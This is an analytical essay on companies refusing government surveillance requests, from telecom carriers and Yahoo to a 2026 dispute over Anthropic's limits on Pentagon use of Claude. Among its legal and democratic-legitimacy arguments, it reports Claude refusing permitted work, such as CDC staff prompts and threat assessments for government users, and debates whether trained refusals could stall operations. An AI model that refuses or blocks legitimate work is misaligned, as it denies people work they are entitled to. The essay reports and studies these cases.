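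If Company E was Qwest, the inspector general's draft supports the claim that the company refused, but it also implies that Nacchio first agreed to help. He was still Qwest's chief executive in February 2002, when the head of Company E agreed, and the company's top lawyer later refused. The draft covers a program that began in October 2001, so it can't settle what happened at a meeting in February of that year.

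Qwest's refusal left a gap in the NSA's records but did not stop the program, and the public heard nothing about it for years. The request rested on the president's order alone. A statute forbade phone companies to hand over customer records except in listed circumstances, so a company that waited for a court order was roughly following Congress's instructions rather than overriding them.

A few legislators could not repeal a statute for everyone else by keeping silent about the program. A defender of the program could point out that some legislators knew about it. The NSA had cleared 60 people from Congress by January 2007, and General Michael Hayden, its director until 2005, told the inspector general that no member he briefed had ever said to stop. But Rockefeller had put his doubts in writing.

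Another carrier probably achieved more than Qwest did. According to the NSA's general counsel, the government sought the FISA Court's May 2006 order for telephone records because one company already supplying them no longer wanted to do so merely at the president's request. The order limited who could see the records and required the NSA to report more to the Justice Department. The company had brought a judge into the program, but in secret, and the NSA kept receiving the records.

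### Immunity for the carriers that helped

Customers sued AT&T and other carriers for helping the NSA without court orders. Congress chose to end these lawsuits. *Retroactive Immunity Provided by the FISA Amendments Act of 2008* (Liu, 2008) describes the issue as one of the most contentious in the debate over the Act.

Under the act, the attorney general can stop a suit by certifying that the company acted on a court order, a national security letter (an FBI demand for records that needs no judge's approval) or a directive from the attorney general, according to a summary by Willamette Law Online (2011). Attorney General Michael Mukasey certified that AT&T qualified, and a federal judge in California dismissed the case.

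The argument for immunity is that a phone company in 2001 could not judge for itself whether the program was legal. It had a letter stating that the attorney general considered the program lawful, but it could not see the classified analysis behind it. If the program was illegal, the officials who designed it were more to blame than the companies that believed them. Cindy Cohn of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represented the customers, said that the immunity law robbed innocent people of their rights without due process (ACLU of Illinois' *Judge Rules Telecoms Have Immunity Under Unconstitutional FISA Amendments Act*). The customers' side also objected that Congress had handed a legislative decision to the attorney general, who belonged to the administration that had run the program.

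The federal appeals court in California upheld the carriers' immunity in December 2011, according to Justia's *Hepting, et al. v. AT&T Corp., et al* (2011). It also allowed a suit against the government to continue that day, as Lawfare reported, so the carriers' immunity did not automatically protect the NSA.

Immunity is the one decision in this history that elected representatives clearly made, and they made it in public, knowing roughly what the carriers had done. But carriers that had helped without a court order paid no damages in these lawsuits, and Qwest gained nothing by refusing. Given that precedent, a company lawyer who received a similar letter today could reasonably guess that Congress would protect the company from lawsuits if the program turned out to be illegal.

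### Yahoo's challenge in the secret courts

The Protect America Act of August 2007 let the government order companies to help with surveillance of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. Starting in November 2007, the government used the act to demand access to certain Yahoo customers' communications, according to a news report quoted by Talking Biz News. Yahoo refused and asked the FISA Court to block the demand, arguing that it violated its customers' Fourth Amendment rights.

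The government's lawyers told the appeals court that the FISA Court should not have let Yahoo bring its challenge, as The Commercial Dispatch reported. On the substance, they argued that every appeals court to decide the question had upheld warrantless foreign intelligence surveillance. Yahoo lost in the FISA Court but did not comply at once, so the Justice Department asked for a fine of at least $250,000 a day. The amount would have doubled every week, according to ITPro's *Yahoo reveals fine threats of up to $250,000 by US government*. At that rate, Yahoo would have owed about $26 million after four weeks and $1.8 billion after ten. The judge threatened a fine in less specific terms, and Yahoo yielded in May 2008.

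The appeals court for FISA cases ruled against Yahoo on August 22, 2008. It published a redacted opinion the following January (ODNI, 2014) but left out Yahoo's name, as EFF noted. In the meantime, with the court's permission, the government showed documents from the case to other technology companies to persuade them to comply (ABA Journal's *US threatened $250K daily fine to get Yahoo to turn over users'*). Yahoo's defeat probably made other companies less likely to fight.

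Congress spent the first half of 2008 debating the law that became Section 702, which replaced the Protect America Act. Throughout that debate, voters didn't know that a large company was arguing in secret that the earlier act was unconstitutional. The executive didn't release most of the documents about the challenge until September 2014, more than a year after Snowden's leak.

Yahoo challenged a statute that Congress had passed in public, but it left the final decision to the courts. It asked judges whether Congress had exceeded its powers under the Constitution, a question American democracy leaves to judges, and it obeyed when they ruled against it. The challenge delayed surveillance of its customers by about six months at most, and it meant that the secret courts heard from an opposing lawyer. Judge Howard had heard from none when he approved the telephone program in 2006.

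### Microsoft and the Israeli intelligence unit

In a joint investigation published on August 6, 2025, The Guardian and two Israeli outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. According to Amnesty International, which campaigns against such surveillance, the system let the unit collect, replay and analyze millions of civilians' calls.

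The unit was a customer of Microsoft, which had no court order to obey or contest. Microsoft's standard terms of service prohibit using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The company opened a review and on September 25 told employees that it had disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote that "Microsoft is not a government or a country" and presented the decision as an ordinary choice about which customers to serve.

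According to Smith, Microsoft never looked at the stored data, because it promises customers not to. It examined its own financial records, emails and other business documents, and found evidence that supported "elements" of the reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft could not get. Microsoft might never have enforced its rule without the newspaper's reporting.

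Microsoft's action may have had little practical effect. The unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the article, weeks before Microsoft acted, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to a request for comment, according to the Guardian report excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Israel/OPT*. Microsoft also continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel.

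It is hard to say whose decision Microsoft overrode. The published accounts describe no vote in Israel's parliament on storing these calls, and the Palestinians whose calls the unit recorded can't vote in Israeli elections. Still, Israel has an elected government, and a critic could fairly ask why an American company should judge its military's intelligence methods. Microsoft withdrew its help but left Israel free to continue the surveillance with its own equipment or another company's.

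### The companies' own lack of a mandate

In a passage quoted in *Cooperation or Resistance?*, Rozenshtein warned that "we shouldn't rely on surveillance intermediaries to cure any democratic deficits." These companies' executives may have unusual views about surveillance, and the market pushes the companies only loosely toward what the public wants.

In January 2006, Google refused a US government subpoena for millions of users' searches, while Microsoft, Yahoo and AOL complied with similar ones. Days later, Google launched a censored search engine in China, and many commentators suspected that it had fought the subpoena partly to repair its reputation. Google may have been right to object to such a broad demand, but people who rely on a company to resist surveillance are also relying on its need for good publicity at the time.

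The way a company resists also matters. *Surveillance Intermediaries* distinguishes resistance that strengthens democratic supervision, by rousing public opinion or involving Congress and the courts, from technical changes that prevent the government from using its lawful powers. Apple's 2016 dispute with the FBI involved both. The FBI wanted to open the iPhone of a terrorist who had helped murder 14 people in San Bernardino, California. Apple publicly contested a court order to help, and the country argued about it for months. But the FBI needed that help only because Apple had already decided, without asking anyone, how hard its phones would be to open.

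By this standard, Yahoo's challenge is the easiest to defend. The carrier that asked for a court order in 2006 also did well, although secrecy kept Congress and the public from benefiting much. Microsoft's decision is harder to classify. The company acted alone, but its customer had no legal power to demand the service, and no court had ruled that the customer was entitled to it.

A company's freedom to refuse the government depends on whether it faces a request, an order or a contract. It can decline a request, as Company E and one internet provider eventually did, and it should decline when a statute forbids what officials are asking for. It must obey a valid order unless a court sets the order aside. Either the company or the government can refuse a contract if it dislikes the terms, as long as no law compels the sale. The Pentagon's disagreement with Anthropic began as a contract dispute.

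Refusal also has more effect when the government can't get what it needs elsewhere. In *Secrecy Surrogates*, the law professor Ashley Deeks argues that technology companies can check secret programs without leaking them, but only as long as the executive needs their cooperation. She acknowledges that the companies have no constitutional tie to the public. Yahoo had leverage because nobody else held its customers' emails, which is why the government tried so hard to compel it. Microsoft was renting out storage, which other companies also sell. An AI developer is closer to Microsoft's position unless its model is much better than its competitors'.

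## Whose decision did Anthropic's restrictions override?

The US military used Claude for about two years, under terms that banned both disputed uses, before anyone in the government called those terms a security risk. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes how that changed. The order relies mostly on undisputed facts.

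### From the usage policy to the ultimatum

In March 2025 the Department of War started using Claude Gov, a version of Claude for national security customers, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The usage policy for this work had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) also lists weapons development. But the policy had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare," the court record's term for the use of fully autonomous weapons.

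At first the Department didn't treat these prohibitions as a problem. While they were in force, the Department gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

That fall the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Department platform. The Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. From December 4 to March 4, Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei warned that a surveillance project using Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He repeatedly offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

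Hegseth's January 9 memo made the demand on Anthropic a rule for every AI company, in a section about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism." The policy was public, but the uses it permitted might be secret, since "any lawful use" includes classified uses.

Hegseth met Amodei and other Anthropic representatives on February 24. According to an Anthropic executive's account, which the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. But he said the Department had many other vendors that had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the rest of the government. Alternatively, he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the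 Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense needs. Lin later observed that Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

### Two designations

On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. He gave the Department of War and some other agencies up to six months to phase them out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation on X and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military." He wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people, "not unelected tech executives," would determine the future of the armed forces.

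The written justification came afterward. Michael's four-page memo is dated March 2, the next business day, and Hegseth made the formal designations on March 3. Anthropic received two notices on March 4, each under a different law. In its appeal brief, Anthropic (2026) said it did not receive the full determination under one of those laws until March 19.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
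|---|---|---|
| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | The same kinds of harm, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Effect on Anthropic | No role in Department contracts for national security systems | No Claude in the Department's systems or in contractors' work for it |
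| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Department, 2–1, September 25 |

An interagency review under the 2018 act could eventually extend the exclusion to civilian agencies, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026).

On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract. "I think we are very close here," he wrote. Two days earlier, he had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security in a memo, and Lin found the two statements hard to reconcile.

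### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Under the published terms, lawful use is the general standard, and the limits are based mostly on existing law and the Pentagon's own policies.

In a leaked internal memo, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's "safety layer" as "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Department of lying about it. OpenAI had just won the business that Anthropic lost, but outside critics also doubted that OpenAI's limits would hold.

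On paper, OpenAI seems to have kept more technical control than Anthropic had. Claude Gov included a monitor that scored prompts for risk, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the monitor could not stop anything. OpenAI runs its own classifiers to check for breaches. Hegseth objected to a vendor holding a veto, yet the Department signed with a company that may be better able to detect, and perhaps stop, a forbidden use. He probably cared more about who wrote the limits. Anthropic wanted to prohibit two uses even if the law allowed them, while OpenAI mostly accepted limits the government had already written.

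### What Anthropic's restrictions could do

Lin found that the usage policy for the Department was "a purely contractual limit." Anthropic could not enforce it technically and could not directly see how the Department used Claude. Once the Department had installed a model, Anthropic could not alter it, shut it down or read the prompts. Anthropic could supply a new model, but the Department and its cloud providers tested each one before approving it. The government did not dispute any of this.

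If an analyst had used Claude to search millions of Americans' location records, the search would have violated the contract, but Anthropic would probably have learned of it only from a leak, as Microsoft did with the phone calls the Israeli military stored.

The judges in Washington emphasized that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse certain tasks, and that these limits had stopped it from doing work government users requested, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports refusals involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material that described violence. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion, reasoned that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training," so the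 Department could reasonably worry that a critical defense system might "fail to engage" as expected.

Both descriptions can be accurate, because a usage policy limits what customers may ask for, while training shapes what the model will do when they ask. In her order, Lin lists training as one of Claude's protections and notes that Claude Gov has some of the same protections as the commercial version. Her finding that the limit was contractual applies to the usage policy, not to everything Claude might refuse. The two descriptions also cover different times, since Anthropic had no control over a model the Department had already installed but a great deal over the next one while training it.

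The best-documented refusals had little to do with the two prohibitions. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some staff prompts. When Anthropic learned of this, it worked with its partners and the government to adapt the model to the agency's work. Lin found no sign that the CDC thought the limits were malicious or even careless. The refusals that PJ Media lists may also reflect general caution, since Anthropic developed Claude Gov to handle more national security work. None of these published examples shows Claude refusing a task because it amounted to mass surveillance or autonomous warfare.

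Katsas's conclusion is therefore a prediction. A company that can train a model to refuse some requests could train it to refuse others, and the Department's tests might miss a refusal that occurs only in unusual circumstances. This concern is reasonable, but it applies to any AI developer. In the California case, the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

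### Two courts, two rulings

Lin ruled largely for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism of the government. The Department had accepted the same restrictions for two years, the private negotiations had been respectful, and the penalties came the day after Amodei's public refusal. She also found that Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond before the government excluded it.

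In Lin's view, the designation also failed under Section 3252 because Congress had aimed that law at covert acts by hostile parties. Lawfare traces the law to an incident in which a foreign intelligence service used malware on a USB drive to break into classified military networks, which is very different from an open disagreement about contract terms. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. But Lin rejected a separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she stressed that the Department was free to choose another vendor.

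The appeals court had deferred more to the Department from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while the case continued. It was reluctant to manage how the Department acquired AI during an active conflict, and it thought the financial risk to one company was relatively limited, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

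On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas's opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined, interpreted "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control," so training Claude to refuse things was enough to count as manipulating it. The majority accepted that the company had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 act concerns what a supplier does to a product, not why. It concluded that Hegseth had stayed within his authority because weighing the risks of a new technology was his responsibility.

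On this reading, almost every AI developer manipulates its product and so meets the definition, since all of them train their models to behave in some ways and not others. The act would still require the Department to find a significant risk.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed the 2018 act to protect government systems from threats such as foreign sabotage, and did not have in mind an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat." At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach," according to Law & Crime's *Judge surprisingly unloads on Hegseth's 'spectacular overreach'*.

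The different wording of the two laws explains much of the disagreement. One law concerns subversion by "an adversary," which hardly describes a company that openly refuses a contract term. The other applies to "any person," which certainly includes such a company. The courts' findings about the government's motive are harder to reconcile. Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism had substantially motivated the designation before her. The majority in Washington found that the Department excluded the company because it refused a term the Department considered essential. Both rulings can stand because the designations were legally separate actions, but Hegseth made both on the same day in response to the same dispute.

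Fifteen outside briefs supported Anthropic in Washington and one supported the government. Anthropic's supporters included the former defense secretary Leon Panetta, retired senior officers and Alan Rozenshtein, the scholar who warned against relying on technology companies to fix democratic deficits. The briefs suggest that people with national security experience can reject the Pentagon's position, though their number doesn't make the company right.

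On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full court. It argues that the ruling turns a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court does not seem to have ruled on the petition by early December. The Department can therefore still exclude Claude under the 2018 act, while Lin's ruling against the broader measures appears to remain in force.

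### Refusing a sale, setting conditions and blocking a task

Hegseth's phrase "veto power" combines several things a company might do: refuse to sell to the government, sell on conditions, or make its product stop working when an official uses it in a particular way.

Anthropic turned down a contract term, which left the government free to use another supplier or any power Congress had given it to compel the sale. Hegseth mentioned the Defense Production Act but didn't invoke it. If he had, Anthropic would have faced an order purportedly based on a statute, and a court could have decided whether the act allowed the government to demand Claude without restrictions.

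A condition limits the government only if the government agrees to it. The Department had accepted both prohibitions in its existing arrangements with Anthropic and its partners, so enforcing them then would have held officials to their own promise. Once the Department wanted different terms, it could stop buying Claude. A condition can still put pressure on a customer who depends on the product, and Claude was already part of the military's operational systems. But Amodei had offered to help with a transition, and Hegseth said there were many other vendors.

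Blocking a task during an operation is much more serious. A commander who has planned around a system may have no substitute when it stops, and lives may be at risk. Someone who thinks Anthropic had every right to refuse a sale could still object to this. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior during a war. In the California case, the government abandoned that claim because Anthropic had no access to installed models, and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly build limits into a future model.

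If a company openly tells the Department that a model won't do something, planners can test it and use another tool for that task, but if the company hides the limit, it makes that choice for them. Anthropic stated its two prohibitions openly, and Lin found no articulable basis for believing that it planned any sabotage.

Anthropic came closest to interfering in an operation when an unnamed executive asked a military software vendor about Claude's use in one. Anthropic's court filings, citing press reports, identify that operation as the capture of Maduro. The government's files don't show whether the executive was worried about legality, morality or Claude's abilities. Michael identified no step that Anthropic took to stop Claude's use, and Amodei told the Department that the company had no objection to it.

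If Michael's disputed account of having to call Anthropic for exceptions is right, company executives could have ended up deciding whether an operation went ahead. The legitimacy objection would be much stronger against that than against a fixed rule. But such calls would have been a way around the prohibitions, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

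### Voters, Congress, the president, the secretary and the agencies

Anthropic's refusal frustrated Hegseth's decision about the terms on which his Department would buy AI. No public evidence shows that it overrode a decision by voters, Congress or the president to carry out either of the prohibited uses.

| Who | Relevant decision before Anthropic refused | Effect of the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Voters | None on either use | None on anything they had decided |
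| Congress | No statute ordered either use or required vendors to permit it | None on anything it had enacted |
| President | No known order for either use | None known |
| Secretary | AI contracts must allow any lawful use | He could not buy Claude on those terms |
| Agencies | No known plan for either use | None known on any operation |

**Voters.** Hegseth invoked the American people, but they had elected Trump 14 months before the January memo and did not vote on contract terms for AI. They could judge the dispute afterward, since both sides argued in public. They gave Democrats control of the House in November 2026, but that election involved many issues, so it would be a stretch to treat it as a verdict on Claude.

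**Congress.** Section 3252 and the 2018 act let officials keep risky products out of government systems. Neither law orders mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, or gives the government a right to buy a product without conditions. Congress funds the Department and has allowed it to buy AI, but a general power to buy doesn't specify what terms sellers must accept.

**The president.** Trump didn't publicly order Anthropic to allow either use before it refused. On February 27, he ordered agencies to stop using the company's products. In June, he directed agencies in NSPM-11 to prevent vendors from blocking their use of essential AI systems. A company that insisted on similar limits today could therefore conflict with a presidential policy as well as Hegseth's, but it still wouldn't be overriding a statute.

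An elected president appointed Secretary Hegseth and the Senate confirmed him, so his contracting policy has some democratic authority. The policy was also public, so voters and legislators could object to it. But "override" may be too strong a word for what Anthropic did, because it denied Hegseth only one product on his preferred terms, and the policy survived. OpenAI signed an agreement at once, and by May the Pentagon had agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks.

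The commercial Claude model stopped CDC employees from doing some of their work. The CDC is a public health agency that Congress openly funds, so Anthropic's design choices probably interfered with activities that had good democratic authorization. The legitimacy objection therefore has some force against Claude's general refusals, which Anthropic corrected when it learned of them. It has less force against the two contractual prohibitions, because no public record shows that they stopped any official from doing anything.

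### The case that Congress left this to the secretary

A defender of the Pentagon could argue that this analysis requires the wrong kind of approval, because the elected branches had already settled who should decide. Congress can't write a statute for every piece of software, so in 2018 it let agencies decide which suppliers were too risky. The appeals court held that Hegseth had used this power lawfully.

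The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief for the government, argues more broadly in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that decisions about the conduct of war must stay with officials who answer to the president and the American people. It adds that a vendor that can withhold or change important technology may endanger an operation even if the vendor means no harm.

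The argument from the 2018 act strongly supports the exclusion, at least while the ruling stands. But it concerns what the Department may do after a company refuses its terms, not whether the company must accept them. Congress may have given Hegseth the power to remove Claude without deciding that Anthropic should allow mass surveillance or autonomous warfare.

People also disagree about what Congress delegated. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the majority relied on a dictionary even though Congress's statements pointed to narrower threats. If Henderson and Frazier are right, Hegseth used the act for something Congress never intended, and even the exclusion lacked Congress's authority.

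Congress had also attached conditions to the power it delegated. Under Section 3252, the secretary must tell several congressional committees which less intrusive measures he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent the committees six identical letters that discussed no such measures. The risk assessment was supposed to come from the under secretary for intelligence but came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. The committees do not appear to have asked for more information. Legislators can hardly have approved reasoning that the letters left out, though a defender could count the lack of questions as acceptance.

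The institute's argument about accountability applies to the choice of suppliers, because voters can punish a president whose defense secretary buys the wrong software. Holding officials responsible for how they use the software is harder. If the Pentagon had no interest in either of the disputed uses, as its spokesman said, Anthropic's prohibitions didn't interfere with anything the Department was planning, and Hegseth was trying to preserve the freedom to decide on those uses later.

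Officials can reasonably want that freedom, since they can't predict what a future war will require. But under an "any lawful use" clause, they could make the later decision in secret, based on a classified legal opinion. Where that decision fell on the four-step scale of authorization would depend on which law they relied on and how many legislators knew about the decision.

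## Does missing authorization give a company the right to decide?

The lack of democratic authorization for a secret use of AI doesn't by itself make a company the right body to forbid it. Anthropic's freedom to turn down a contract comes from ordinary commercial law, and it would have the same freedom if Congress had approved both disputed uses in open session. Missing authorization matters more narrowly, because critics can't accuse a company of overriding the people's decision if the people never made one. Several other serious objections remain.

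### Declining to take part and making the rule

If a city never approved the demolition of a building, the demolition contractor doesn't gain the power to decide what happens to it. Gantt (2026), a Harvard law student, makes this kind of objection in *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*. He agrees with both of Anthropic's prohibitions but thinks the company should not have been the one to set them. He calls the practice "reverse regulation," because private firms dictate how public institutions may use a critical technology. In his view, Anthropic was deciding for almost 350 million Americans what their military may do with AI.

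The best answer comes from Rob Wiblin, a podcast host who has called for more government oversight of AI companies for years. In *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?*, Wiblin (2026) thinks critics confuse two ideas when they ask whether Anthropic's supporters believe in democracy. Democracy requires that the public choose its leaders and that those leaders make decisions about national security, but it doesn't require private people to supply their labor and products for any purpose the government likes, on terms that the government alone sets. So the contractor may refuse to bring her bulldozer, but she may not chain the gates shut to keep out whoever the city hires instead.

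Palmer Luckey doesn't seem to accept this distinction. His charge of "corporatocracy," as Fortune (2026) reported it, also covers a company's choice of "who they'll work with." Taken literally, the charge would make it undemocratic for a construction firm to turn down a prison contract.

Alan Rozenshtein's comparison in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules* (2026) is harder to answer. He accepts that companies may choose their customers and terms, but points out that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military an F-35 fighter and then tell the Pentagon which missions it could fly. A condition on use goes further than a refusal to sell, but it binds only a buyer who agrees to it and covers only the seller's product. If the Pentagon promised Lockheed not to fly F-35s over some country, it could send a different plane. Gantt therefore overstates what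 Anthropic did, which was to limit what the military could do with Claude. How much that differs from limiting what the military can do with AI depends on how many other AI models it could use instead.

### Is a company less accountable than a president?

An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) admires Anthropic's stand but questions why people should trust a company that could change its mind tomorrow. AI companies have often changed their minds. According to Gantt, seven of them promised the Biden White House in 2023 to test their models for safety before release, and most had quietly backed away from that promise by 2025. Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety commitments. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic said that unilateral commitments no longer seemed to make sense if competitors were "blazing ahead." In June 2026 the company also filed to go public, and its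 new shareholders may not want to lose government business over a principle.

| | The president | Anthropic's leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Who can remove them | Voters, at an election; Congress, by impeachment | The company's board |
| Who can stop a decision | Congress and the courts, if they learn of it | Congress and the courts; customers can only leave |
| What outsiders may not see | Classified programs and the legal opinions behind them | Contract terms, training methods and private exceptions |
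| What they control | The armed forces, intelligence agencies and federal law enforcement | The company's own products |

The president is clearly more accountable than Anthropic overall. His advantage is much smaller for a program that voters haven't heard of, but secrecy doesn't make Anthropic any more accountable. The company's best defense is that it controls so little. People with more power over others need a stronger mandate, and Anthropic can't arrest anyone or put them on a watchlist. It can only refuse to provide the government with one product.

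Anthropic also keeps secrets. Astral Codex Ten's *The Pentagon Threatens Anthropic* noted during the dispute that the exact text of the company's contract was not available. In January 2026 Anthropic published a 79-page "constitution" describing the values it wants Claude to have. But according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri 2026), it told TIME that it wouldn't necessarily train models for the military on the same document, so the public may not be able to read the rules for the models that soldiers use.

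Abiri argues that publishing rules makes a company transparent without making it accountable to the people who live under those rules. The company's values also may not match the public's. In 2023, Anthropic helped run an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans contributed principles for an AI constitution, and the result overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution by only about half.

If Anthropic secretly dropped its ban on mass surveillance, Americans would lose a protection they thought they had. That possibility makes a company's promise a poor safeguard, but it doesn't show that the company was wrong to impose the ban. If it secretly added a limit instead, Wiblin's distinction couldn't excuse it, because a company that hides a limit in its product hasn't declined to sell anything.

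### Could private limits make a public law less likely?

Gantt argues that a company's restrictions can do harm even when they are wise. If the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, he writes, the terms would have taken effect without protests, hearings or votes. People who might have demanded a law would have had less reason to, and voters would have learned less about the administration's approach to military AI. He contrasts this with domestic spying, where the public reaction led to FISA.

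Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, found in experiments that relatively modest voluntary programs to limit companies' environmental harm made voters, activists and government officials less likely to seek stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined. These results may not apply to Anthropic, which was restraining a government customer rather than itself. A well-known company's decision could also alert people to a problem and make them want a law.

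Anthropic's defenders can reply that the restrictions did start a debate, and Gantt concedes that the standoff "produced a spectacle." But the public argument began only when the Pentagon demanded that the restrictions be removed. A published restriction is therefore most likely to start a debate when somebody contests it, and Gantt is probably right that a restriction both sides accept won't start one.

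His argument is weaker for secret programs. A private limit can't relieve public pressure for a law if the public doesn't know there is anything to regulate. A company can also challenge secret operations without leaking anything, as Ashley Deeks noted in Lawfare. Anthropic didn't have to describe anything the Pentagon was doing with Claude to tell the public which two uses it would not support.

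Congress passed FISA only after agencies had spied on Americans for years, so Gantt's history also suggests, uncomfortably, that a better law may come only after a scandal. A company that hopes for such a law has only a weak reason to help cause the scandal, but it has good reason to say publicly that its terms are no substitute for a law.

### What if another company refuses a different government?

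Rozenshtein asks readers to imagine a more normal administration in 2029, of either party. Suppose xAI, Elon Musk's company, refuses to let that administration use its model for asylum processing or civil rights enforcement. He uses the example to argue that a president must be free to drop a supplier. It is also a good test for Anthropic's supporters, many of whom would presumably be appalled by xAI's refusal.

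The consistent answer is to let both sides refuse. As Rozenshtein puts it, "Neither side gets to conscript the other." The company can keep its limits, and the government, as Judge Lin said of the Department, can find another vendor.

But xAI's refusal would be harder to defend than Anthropic's. Congress created the asylum system by public statute, and candidates argue about it in elections. If xAI withheld its model from that work, critics could fairly say that it was obstructing a decision by the people's representatives, and xAI couldn't reply that nobody had authorized the work. Anthropic can make that reply only because no public law has approved either of the uses it prohibited, and it could no longer do so if Congress passed such a law.

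Wiblin suggests that a far-sighted defense secretary might welcome limits in a contract, because they could restrain a less scrupulous successor. That is possible, but the successor could let the contract expire and sign a new one with another company.

Rozenshtein argues that Anthropic's stance can't really constrain the government, which will get unrestricted AI from another company. This creates a dilemma for Anthropic's defenders. If the Pentagon can easily replace Claude, the refusal barely interferes with government decisions, but it also protects very few people. If it can't, the refusal may protect people, but it also gives an unelected company real power over policy.

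### When the government has nowhere else to go

In February 2026 the Pentagon was closer to relying on a single AI supplier than it was later. Astral Codex Ten reported hearing that Claude was the only advanced model already integrated into classified systems, apart from a version of Grok that was reportedly not good enough, and said that replacing Claude would be merely annoying. According to Abiri, however, the military kept using Claude in Iran after the president's ban because it was too deeply integrated to remove. By May the Pentagon had agreements with eight other companies, so the worst of this dependence may have lasted only months. It could last for years if one company's model were far better than all the others.

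Wiblin's distinction between declining and ruling means much less in that situation. If one of ten ferry companies refuses to carry soldiers to an island, the army takes another boat, but if the only ferry company refuses, it has more or less decided that the army isn't going.

The government could still try to compel the company to help. Astral Codex Ten argues that if a law allows the Pentagon to compel Anthropic's help, the company should obey or accept the punishment for civil disobedience. Officials would probably look authoritarian and get bad publicity for forcing unwilling scientists to build a surveillance program, which the post calls "the system functioning as intended." This is a good answer because an order to an unwilling company is likely to attract attention, and a judge can then decide whether the law permits it. It works less well in an emergency, when the government may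 need the model before a court can rule.

The government would have the same difficulty if every supplier adopted the same limit, because it could no longer buy elsewhere. The companies' route to that limit would then matter. If ten companies separately concluded that their models were too unreliable to choose targets, the Pentagon would learn something important about the technology. If they agreed among themselves to deny a use to every government, they would be acting much like an unelected legislature. In either case, officials who still wanted the capability would probably have to ask Congress for money to build it or for a law requiring companies to sell it. That could bring a secret plan to more legislators, although the experiments by Malhotra and colleagues suggest that voters would also be most complacent then.

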